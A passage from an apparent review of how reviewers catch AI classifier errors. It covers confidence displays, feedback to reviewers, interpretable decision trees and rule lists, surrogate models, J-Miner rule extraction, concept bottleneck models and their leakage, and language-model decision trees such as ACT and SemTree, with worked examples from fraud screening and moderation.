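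Well-calibrated confidence levels may not be enough to help reviewers catch errors. Jain and colleagues' AI was fairly well calibrated, but showing its verdict with a confidence level led to overreliance and did not significantly improve accuracy. This is a weak test of displaying probabilities, because every case in the analysis had a confidence of 62% or less, so the confidence levels differed little between cases. The same confidence levels were useful for deciding which sentences to send to people.

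In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, a warning that the AI was unsure made no significant difference when added to an explanation. But in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study, students who saw probabilities corrected more errors than those who saw rationales. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests replacing percentages with "low", "medium" and "high", because people struggle to use probabilities. This loses information, since fraud scores of 0.80 and 0.95 might both become "high" even though flags scored 0.80 are wrong four times as often. The article also suggests telling reviewers which kinds of case the AI handles badly, which would help them decide where to look without a number for each case.

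### Correcting misconceptions

An explanation can also address a mistake the reviewer is likely to make. Suppose analysts tend to clear foreign payments that look like holiday spending. The screen could show that the cardholder used the physical card in a shop near home ten minutes earlier. This addresses the analyst's probable assumption that the cardholder is abroad, which a standard list of reasons may not do.

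Contrastive explanations, which set the reasons for one answer against those for another, similarly reduce overreliance but make people reject more correct outputs, according to Jain and colleagues' summary of earlier research. An explanation meant to correct a misconception carries the opposite risk, because it may lead the analyst to abandon a correct decision when the classifier is wrong.

Reviewers can also misunderstand the explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit-limit decision. When an explanation lacked the information participants wanted, they often made plausible assumptions instead. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct these assumptions.

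Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that tells users when and why an explanation can't answer their question, then gives them a different one that can. If an analyst subtracted the new device's attribution from the card payment's score, such a chatbot could point out the mistake and rescore the payment with a known device.

In an online experiment with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support. The experiment tested whether people understood explanations, not whether they caught wrong decisions. A conversation about every flag would also be slow, so the method may suit training better than daily work.

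### Learning from outcomes

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when an AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer after each case. Only ten studies included any conditions with feedback.

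The measure *g* is a standardised difference like Haag's, but it compares the person and AI together with whichever of them did better alone.

| Conditions | Number of results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

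When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together clearly performed worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, joint performance tended to exceed that of the better one alone, although the interval includes zero. The estimated difference between these two conditions was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

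This comparison is between studies, none of which varied whether participants received feedback, so the ones that provided it may have had better results for other reasons, such as more suitable tasks. Berger and colleagues ran 12 further analyses, each accounting for one other known difference between the studies, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. Differences nobody recorded could still explain the better results. The most encouraging estimate is also based on only 24 results, from at most ten studies.

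Berger and colleagues warn that people learn less from delayed or noisy feedback. People can even learn the wrong lesson when they get feedback on only some cases. Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 flags, of which 800 are correct, and lifts 100 and upholds 900. The analyst later learns from fraud reports about every fraud they let through, but only a quarter of the wrongly blocked cardholders complain.

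| Analyst's decision | Cases | Actual errors | Errors the analyst hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the flag | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Uphold the flag | 900 | 120 (13%) | 30 (3%) |

Lifting a flag is one and a half times as likely to be a mistake as upholding one, but the feedback analysts get makes it look six times as likely. An analyst who learned from this feedback would overrule the classifier less often and catch fewer of its errors.

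The bank could correct the imbalance by phoning a random sample of cardholders whose payments it blocked. It could also let analysts practise on closed cases with known outcomes, where feedback can be immediate. The practice set could include enough cases in which the classifier was wrong. Old cases become less useful as fraud patterns change or the bank updates its classifier.

Some outcomes never become known. For example, a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. The lender could approve a small random sample of borderline applicants and accept the losses, or have experienced colleagues review decisions independently. Colleagues can give feedback quickly, but they may share the reviewer's mistakes.

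Even complete feedback on a single case is an unreliable guide to whether the decision was sound. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The analyst is less likely to overreact to one bad outcome when shown results for a group of similar cases, such as "40 of your last 50 flags of this kind were fraudulent".

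## Would a rule list or decision tree serve reviewers better?

Every explanation described so far accompanies a classifier that the reviewer can't read. A bank could instead make its decisions with a readable model, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree. Or it could keep its classifier and give analysts a surrogate, a readable model fitted to the classifier's outputs.

### Growing a decision tree

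A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, each about one feature. Every case in the same final group, or leaf, gets the same label. Most software builds trees greedily. It picks the question that best separates the labels, divides the data by the answer, and repeats this within each part.

Gini impurity is a common measure of how mixed a group is. If a share *q* of the payments in a group are fraudulent,

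Gini impurity = 1 − q² − (1 − q)² = 2q(1 − q)

This is the chance that two random draws from the group have different labels. It is 0 if all the payments have the same label and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed.

Suppose the bank has 400 past payments, 100 for each combination of the two features, and the fraud rates match the classifier's scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.80. Of the 400 payments, 140 are fraudulent. The figures in brackets are the impurity of each group.

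| Question | "Yes" group | "No" group | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.455 |
| New device? | 110 frauds in 200 (0.495) | 30 frauds in 200 (0.255) | 0.375 |
| Foreign merchant? | 100 frauds in 200 (0.500) | 40 frauds in 200 (0.320) | 0.410 |

The device question lowers impurity more, so it comes first. Asking about the merchant next lowers impurity from 0.495 to 0.370 among payments from new devices, but only from 0.255 to 0.250 among payments from known devices. Both resulting groups of known-device payments would pass anyway, so the software can stop splitting the known-device payments. The finished tree flags a payment only if the device is new and the merchant is foreign, just as the classifier does.

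Choosing one question at a time can go wrong. Suppose instead that payments are fraudulent whenever exactly one of the two features is present. Neither feature is then useful alone, so greedy software first picks a third feature, such as the time of day, if it matches the right label 60% of the time. If the tree has room for only one more question, it stays at 60% accuracy, although a tree using the other two features would always be right. Wang and Johansson (2026), in *MotherTree*, built artificial tasks on this principle and found that most tree-learning methods got sharply worse when trees had only as many levels as the task required.

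### Rule lists and scorecards

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
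2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the same data, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs.

A scorecard gives points for each feature, and the reviewer adds them up. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. If nothing else on the card applies, a 22-year-old with three prior arrests scores 2, which means a 73.1% risk of arrest. A score of 1 means 50% and a score of 3 means 88.1%, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The program that learned this card allows only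 whole-number points from −10 to 10 and penalises every feature it uses.

For the card payment, one point per feature and a flag at two points would reproduce the classifier's decisions.

### Provably best small trees

Greedy mistakes can be avoided by comparing whole trees instead of single questions. Modern solvers look for the tree with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

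where λ is the price of a leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error. The 400 payments give these results:

| Tree | Misclassified | Leaves | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 35% | 1 | 0.36 |
| Device only | 30% | 2 | 0.32 |
| Device, then merchant if the device is new | 20% | 3 | 0.23 |
| Device, then merchant in every case | 20% | 4 | 0.24 |

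With many features there are too many possible trees to try them all, so solvers use a method called branch and bound. If a solver has found a tree that scores 0.23, where lower is better, and can prove that every tree starting with a certain question scores at least 0.25, it discards all of those trees without building any.

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier comparisons, greedy trees performed 1 to 2 percentage points worse than optimal ones on average, and as much as 10 points worse on some datasets. The paper's method searches thoroughly near the top of the tree, where a poor choice does the most damage, and greedily near the leaves. It runs over 100 times faster than the best optimal solvers, with almost no loss of performance.

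An "optimal" tree is the best one for the training data, but it may not be the best for next month's payments. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), optimal trees often fit the quirks of their training data and are practical only up to a depth of four questions. Wang and Johansson compared small trees on 64 datasets, using at most 1,000 training cases from each. At the larger training sizes, CART, a greedy method from 1984, did better than the optimal trees. However, their main optimal solver does not explicitly limit the number of leaves, and it minimises errors, whereas Wang and Johansson scored the trees on how well they ranked cases. The result may not apply to solvers that penalise each leaf.

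### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for people to inspect. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, but one that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

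The bank can partly answer this objection by running both models on the payment under review and withholding the explanation when they disagree. Rudin's next point, that two models can agree on a case for different reasons, is harder to answer. For example, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple, race-dependent model of COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only because race correlates with age and criminal history.

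Two further arguments matter more to reviewers because they concern evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is that a shorter form is less likely to contain a mistake. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three entries has a 3% chance. A reviewer can also check three entries against the records in a minute or two.

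A short rule list or decision tree also lets reviewers see what information the model lacks. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Anyone reading the four-line rule list can see that it also leaves this out. Similarly, an analyst who can see the only two questions in a tree knows that the tree hasn't already taken a confirmed travel notice into account.

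Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin says interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the features are already meaningful, such as ages and amounts. In a project to predict electrical faults in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well.

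Rudin's more general reason is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. If several trees were equally good, a bank could choose the one whose questions its analysts can most easily check. But the reasons in the chosen tree would be partly arbitrary, as with retrained classifiers.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, and recommends starting with simple models. For a bank processing millions of payments, though, the remaining predictive power could be worth a lot of money.

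Newer evidence is less favourable to single trees. Developers now train "tabular foundation models" on many artificial tables so that the models can make predictions on a new table without further training. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), these models often outperform the best older methods but are opaque. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such model, TabPFN, scored 0.872 on a standard measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A random forest, which combines many trees, scored 0.851, and a single decision tree was among the weaker methods. Wang and Johansson also say that combinations of trees always predict better than single trees.

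Neural networks, like small decision trees, can be designed to be interpretable. The one described in *XNNTab* (2025) outperformed standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched the black-box models on some.

Benchmarks like these use fixed datasets, so they leave out the repeated cleaning and rebuilding of features that Rudin credits for the gains in New York. They show that a single tree is usually less accurate on the same data, but not how large the gap would be at a particular bank, which the bank can measure by training both models.

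### Text and images

A scan or a forum post has no ready-made features for a short rule to use. One pixel means nothing alone, and a word can mean opposite things in two posts. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared scorecards based on the presence or absence of 16 words with classifiers made from a small language model. The scorecard was right about toxic comments 58.5% of the time and the classifier 85.5%. For film reviews, the figures were 69.3% and 94.5%. The scorecards had learned from the classifiers' outputs, not from the true labels, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 25 points.

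Rudin accepts that short rules about pixels make no sense. For images, she suggests a different kind of readable model, a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a label. The network actually uses these comparisons to choose the label, and such networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on. A reviewer still has to trust the network's measure of similarity. For text, one alternative is a decision tree in which a language model answers the questions.

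### What people do with a clear model

Suppose the bank's classifier is right 92% of the time and a readable decision tree is right 90% of the time. An analyst accepts 95% of the correct outputs from either and corrects 30% of the classifier's errors, for a joint accuracy of 89.8%. To do as well with the tree, the analyst would have to correct 43% of its errors, so those errors would have to be easier to catch than the classifier's.

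*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested how seeing a model's formula affects people's decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Its formula added or subtracted an amount for each feature, and it used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Nearly all the predictions were the same for everyone, so the main difference was how the model was presented.

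People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But when the model's predictions were good, these people followed them no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the formula could have worked out why, yet in the first two experiments they corrected the prediction less than those who saw a black box.

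Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the odd apartment. Two later results support this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those with a clear model became better at correcting its mistakes. When participants saw an on-screen notice that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the clear model and the black box essentially disappeared.

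The participants were members of the public, and the result depends mostly on one strange apartment. An analyst who used the same short rules every day might find them much less distracting. Even so, a bank that switches to a rule list would be wise to mark unusual cases too, for instance by noting that fewer than one payment in 5,000 has this combination of features.

Readable models also become harder to read as they grow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand, and then to say how it would change if the input changed slightly. Accuracy on these tasks fell as the number of operations rose. A large tree is easier to work through than a long formula, because a reviewer needs to follow only one path through it.

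### Extracting a surrogate tree

If no readable model is accurate enough, the bank can keep its classifier and fit a surrogate. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) is a well-known early method for extracting a tree from a neural network. The basic procedure has changed little since:

1. Gather a large set of cases, either real or invented.
2. Run the classifier on each case and record its output.
3. Fit a tree to these outputs as if they were the true labels.
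4. Measure fidelity on new cases, as the share on which the tree and the classifier agree.

Ordinary trees have few training cases left near the leaves. A surrogate avoids this shortage because the classifier can label as many invented cases as needed. However, the invented cases may be unrealistic, as may the altered copies that LIME and SHAP use.

A small tree fitted to a classifier's labels can also replace the classifier. Wang and Johansson fitted small trees to labels from TabPFN and tested how well the trees predicted the true answers. With 1,000 training cases, these trees ranked first among all the small trees, but with 100 cases the method gave little benefit.

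### The problem with overall fidelity

Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 10,000 payments. A surrogate that never flags anything agrees with the classifier on the other 9,800, so its fidelity is 98%, but it can't explain any of the flags. The table compares this surrogate with a more useful one.

| | Never flags | Useful tree |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reproduced | 0 of 200 (0%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Passes reproduced | 9,800 of 9,800 (100%) | 9,604 of 9,800 (98%) |
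| Overall fidelity | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Average of the first two rows | 50% | 89% |

The useless surrogate has the higher overall fidelity. An analyst who reviews only flags needs the figure in the first row, and a supplier who quotes a single percentage may be hiding it. For the 40 flags that the useful tree doesn't reproduce, the screen should show that no explanation is available.

A surrogate could match the classifier on every flag and still give the wrong reasons. For example, it might test whether the payment was in a foreign currency, while the classifier uses the merchant's country. The two nearly always go together, so the surrogate's fidelity would be high. But an analyst who found that the currency had been recorded wrongly would expect the flag to disappear, when it would actually remain.

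### J-Miner

Gao and colleagues extract short rules from classifiers that are themselves language models. They trained a small model separately for six tasks, each with two labels: detecting spam, toxicity, sarcasm and formal writing, and judging whether short posts and film reviews were positive. Their method, J-Miner, builds rules from what happens inside the model as it processes a message:

1. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates the model's internal values into words from its vocabulary. J-Miner does this at each position in the message and at ten of the model's layers, keeping the top three words each time.
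2. It merges the words into one list per message and removes any that would give away the label, such as "spam" or "toxic". Each remaining word is a variable that is either on or off.
3. It compares how often each variable is on when the classifier chooses one label and when it chooses the other, then ranks the variables by the gap.
4. It fits a short rule to the classifier's outputs, using the variables at the top of the ranking.

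Suppose the variable "click" is on in 80% of the messages that the classifier labels as spam and in 5% of the rest, a gap of 0.75. A rule using "click" alone reproduces 80% of the spam labels and 95% of the others, an average of 87.5%. In general, the best average for a single variable is ½ + ½ × gap, so ranking variables by gap puts the most useful ones first.

The final rule is either a scorecard or a logical expression with up to five conditions. For the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the scorecard counts "amazing" as positive evidence and "bad" and "worse" as stronger negative evidence. It gives the message the same negative label as the classifier.

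| Rule | Average fidelity over six tasks |
|---|---|
| Always choose the more common label | 53.7% |
| Scorecard of 16 words found in the text | 71.7% |
| One internal variable | 76.7% |
| Logical expression with up to five conditions | 86.0% |
| Scorecard of 16 internal variables | 88.8% |

The test messages were evenly divided between the two labels, so these figures don't have the 98% problem. The 16-variable scorecard's fidelity varied by task, from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. It also did well on four of the tasks with classifiers built from other small language models, but Gao and colleagues did not test large ones.

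A moderator could easily misread these rules, because the variable names label internal events and their ordinary meanings are only a rough guide. In the example, "amazing" was on because of the word "soooo", and neither "amazing" nor "worse" appears in the message. On average, a variable's name appeared in the text only 9.8% of the times the variable was on.

To check whether the variables matter to the classifier, Gao and colleagues deleted the words that had switched on the most important variable. In one comment, "dark" and "shameless" had switched on the variable "hate", and deleting them changed the label from toxic to non-toxic. Across the six tasks, such deletions moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than random deletions did, but the prediction was right in only 51% to 74% of cases, depending on the task.

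A further experiment shows that an explanation can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reasons. Gao and colleagues trained a small, separate model to predict from the text which of the 16 variables would be on, then applied the same scorecard to its predictions. One version reached 93.3% fidelity, higher than the scorecard achieved with the real internal values, but it got all 16 variables right in only 17% of messages.

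### Using the rule to look for errors

The classifiers made 281 errors on the test messages, and the 16-variable scorecards reproduced 186 of them, or 66.2%. The other numbers in this table follow from the results Gao and colleagues report for each task.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard agrees | 2,717 | 186 | 6.4% |
| Scorecard disagrees | 302 | 95 | 23.9% |
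| All messages | 3,019 | 281 | 8.5% |

The scorecard matches the classifier's decision 90% of the time when the classifier is right, but only 66% of the time when it is wrong. The scorecard is therefore less able to explain the classifier's mistakes, which are what reviewers most need to catch.

Disagreement is somewhat useful as a warning, since a decision is nearly four times as likely to be wrong when the scorecard disagrees with it as when it agrees. But a moderator who checked only the 397 disagreements would find 95 errors and miss 186, and about three in four of the decisions they checked would be correct.

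For the 186 errors the scorecard reproduces, the moderator sees a wrong label supported by a tidy rule. The rule could help by exposing a bad reason, such as "hate" being on because a film review called the plot dark. It could also make the wrong label more convincing. Gao and colleagues did not test their rules on people, so nobody knows which effect is stronger.

A rule can reproduce an error without capturing what went wrong. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the scorecards to the true labels, the new scorecards still made 179 of the 281 errors (63.7%). So most of these errors seem to come from the internal values themselves, not from how the rule combines them. A moderator can't see that from the rule and has to reread the post.

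### Surrogates that reviewers can edit

A reviewer who finds a bad rule in a surrogate usually can't fix it, because changing the surrogate doesn't change the classifier. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a system that removes this limit. It extracts a decision tree from a neural network, lets the user rewrite the tree, and converts the new rules back into a network. It can then suggest better thresholds or a different order of questions. In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them.

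People don't always edit rules to make them more accurate. In an earlier study with 14 students, most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning over the more accurate ones they had been given as a guide. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". If a bank's analysts did the same, the classifier's decisions would match theirs more often, including when theirs were wrong. The bank would need to test every edit on past payments with known outcomes before using it on new ones.

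## How can a learned model and a decision tree make the decision together?

When a case is a photograph or a product listing, a learned model can answer narrow questions about the raw text or image, such as "Does this listing promise that the buyer will grow taller?" An explicit rule, such as a decision tree or a short formula, then turns the answers into a label. The reviewer can read the questions, the answers and the rule that combines them.

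If the decision tree receives only the model's answers, the path shown on the screen is how those answers produced the decision. By contrast, a surrogate only imitates the classifier, and a written rationale may omit what led to the label. However, the path doesn't explain how the model arrived at any of its answers.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a neural network into two parts. The first part, *g*, estimates a fixed list of concepts from an image *x*. The second part, *f*, sees only those concepts:

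label = f(g(x))

For knee X-rays, the list had ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label was the severity of arthritis. For bird photographs, the list had 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the label was one of 200 species.

On the X-rays, the best concept models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 compared with 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, concept models misidentified between 19.9% and 24.3% of photographs, depending on how they were trained, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The larger drawback is that someone has to label every concept in the training images. Some newer versions have a language model propose the concepts and an image-and-text model judge which are present, but *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the concept labels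 are then only as reliable as the image-and-text model.

The design also lets a reviewer correct a concept by hand. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set "bone spur" to "no", and the second part recomputes the severity. When Koh and colleagues replaced two concepts with their true values, the error on X-rays fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In this test, software copied the true values from the labelled data, with no radiologist involved. Koh and colleagues say studies with people are still needed.

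Corrections don't help every model equally. Koh and colleagues trained some versions of the second part on true concept values and others on the first part's estimates. The versions trained on true values were slightly less accurate without corrections, but more accurate once all ten concepts had been corrected. A second part trained on estimates can adapt to their errors, so true values are unfamiliar input. In one version trained with too little weight on concept accuracy, correcting the concepts increased the error slightly. A hospital should therefore test how corrections affect a model's decisions before it tells radiologists to make them.

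### Information hidden in concept scores

Most concept models pass on a score for each concept rather than a yes or no. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that these scores can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. They trained a network to estimate two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The true answer to both was always no, so the concepts could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network predicted odd or even from the two scores with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores varied with how closely a digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which revealed something about which digit it was.

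Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label *y*, *c* is the set of yes-or-no concepts and *ĉ* is the set of scores. Leakage is zero if the scores reveal nothing about the label beyond what the yes-or-no values already reveal.

Suppose a moderation model scores the concept "promises a health benefit", and the score tends to be 0.6 for small sellers and 0.9 for well-known brands. The moderator's screen shows "yes" for both. The second part of the model can still treat them differently, so the type of seller can affect the decision without appearing in the explanation. A moderator who changes the concept to "no" also unknowingly erases this information about the seller.

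Passing on only yes or no blocks the most obvious route for leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together encode a good deal about an image. It can also make the model less accurate, since leakage may be what keeps accuracy up when the list lacks a concept that matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting the second part to the concepts alone can lower accuracy substantially.

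### People correcting concepts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave concept models to 12 doctors with expertise in skin disease and 104 laypeople who played blackjack. Each doctor diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or a harmless growth, with a model that was right on 70% of them. The doctors could move a slider for each concept and watch the suggested diagnosis change. They were right 78.3% of the time, but the study had no group without concepts, so we can't tell whether the concepts helped.

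Seven of the doctors used the sliders, and they were about as accurate as the five who did not (78.6% against 78.0%). Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. On the 32 images where a doctor changed a concept, the doctor's diagnosis matched the model's original one 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other images. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. That doesn't follow, because a doctor can accept the right number of the model's diagnoses and still accept the wrong ones. The doctors may also have used the sliders on images where they already doubted the model.

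The blackjack players chose moves with help from either an accurate or a less accurate model, and a published strategy guide defined the best move.

| What players saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, player changed some | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts, player changed none | 86.6% | 75.7% |

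Concepts improved accuracy overall compared with the suggestion alone (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), but changing them made no significant difference. Corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's suggestions. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighted the concepts differently than people would.

When players did change concepts, they agreed with the model's last suggestion more often than with its first (83.3% against 76.7%). This may be a sign of learning, but players could also have moved the sliders until the model's suggestion matched their own answer. They would then be more confident without having any new evidence. A moderator who is sure that a post is harmless could do the same.

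A larger test had a more encouraging result. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 online participants in total. In the first, 363 people judged whether ten emails were fraudulent. The model was right about eight of the ten and used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Participants were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's label, and 83% with the label and concepts, whether or not they could edit the concepts.

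The three groups with help did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. But when the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). These figures imply that both groups accepted the model's label about 87% of the time when it was right, so the concepts seem to have helped people catch errors without making them reject many more correct answers. The overall gain was small because the model was wrong on only one email in five.

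The second study used photographs of two species of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concept models help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people interact with the model. The last condition is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to interact, and more careful participants may have interacted more. Bogani and colleagues also suggest that wrongly detected concepts can undermine trust in the model.

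### Decision trees with questions in ordinary language

Concept models usually combine their concepts with a formula or a second network. A decision tree is easier to follow, because each case depends only on the questions along one path. *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) builds such trees from a language model's responses. Each node contains a prompt, software converts the response into yes or no, and that answer determines the next prompt. With the language model Llama 2, the trees averaged 84.8% accuracy over 13 text tasks, compared with 73.1% for a single prompt, and used about seven prompts per case.

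However, most of those prompts consisted of randomly chosen training examples rather than questions, and Morris and colleagues say this version is hard to interpret. They also tried readable instructions. For example, one tree for sorting tweets by emotion checks first for love and, further down, for anger.

The Agentic Classification Tree, or ACT, learns readable questions from the start. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, build each node as follows:

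1. Start with a neutral question, which asks only whether the example belongs to the "positive class".
2. Have a language model answer it for every training case, then measure how mixed the "yes" and "no" groups are, using Gini impurity as in an ordinary tree.
3. Give a language model the correctly and wrongly sorted cases in each group, and ask what distinguishes them.
4. Rewrite the question using this feedback and try again. After ten or twenty rounds, keep the question with the lowest impurity and repeat the process within each group.

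In one example, the task was to distinguish tuberculosis from an allergy using patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The neutral question had an impurity of 0.495, barely below the 0.5 of an even mix. The feedback pointed to severe symptoms, so the next question covered coughing up blood, weight loss or high fever, and impurity fell to 0.470. That question was judged too broad in the feedback, so the third version covered only coughing up blood and had an impurity of 0.468.

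That is still a weak separation. If the two groups were the same size, an impurity of 0.468 would mean that about 63% of the patients in each had the same diagnosis. The question is therefore not close to decisive, even when a doctor sees it at the top of a path. The tree's accuracy comes from using about three such questions per patient.

The table gives accuracy on five tasks. Every method except RuleFit uses language models, and the first and third columns show averages over four of these models. RuleFit learns rules about how often particular words occur.

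| Task | One direct prompt | RuleFit | ACT | ACT with GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or allergy | 62.3% | 80.2% | 72.8% | 82.3% |
| Spam emails | 89.4% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules | 84.5% | 96.8% | 93.4% | 98.8% |
| Customers leaving a bank | 49.8% | 63.0% | 65.2% | 68.7% |
| Film reviews | 94.1% | 75.2% | 95.1% | 96.3% |

ACT did better than a single direct prompt on every task. On average, it did worse than RuleFit on two of them, though not when it used GPT-4.1 Mini. On film reviews, the best automatically improved prompt matched ACT at 95.2%. The language models tested were small ones from 2025. ACT improved with stronger models, so it would probably do better with current ones.

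RuleFit's rules set cut-offs on the weights of single words, such as "nasal", and these are less informative to a doctor than a question about a symptom. But a readable ACT question may still fit only its training data. Every patient in this dataset had either tuberculosis or an allergy, so the questions that separate the two may not separate tuberculosis from pneumonia. A question can also be so broad that it restates the decision. For example, "Is this review favourable overall?" would sort film reviews well without explaining why a review counts as favourable.

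### SemTree: an answer for missing information

Many written rules have exceptions, and it is often unclear from the text whether one applies. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) therefore allows the answers Yes, No and Unknown at each node. Each question comes with criteria for all three. The system stores the questions, the answers and the tree separately, so a policy team can reword an unclear question, correct a wrong answer or rebuild a faulty branch without changing the rest.

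To choose a question for a node, SemTree measures information gain, the amount by which the answers reduce uncertainty about the label:

information gain = H(S) − Σ (|Sₐ| / |S|) · H(Sₐ)

S is the set of cases that reach the node, and Sₐ is the subset that gets answer *a*. H is entropy. With two labels, it is 1 for an even mix and 0 if every case has the same label.

Suppose 100 product listings reach a node and half of them break a rule. The question at that node is whether a listing is about children, whom the rule exempts.

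| Answer | Listings | Breaking the rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 | 3 | 0.47 |
| No | 40 | 36 | 0.47 |
| Unknown | 30 | 11 | 0.95 |

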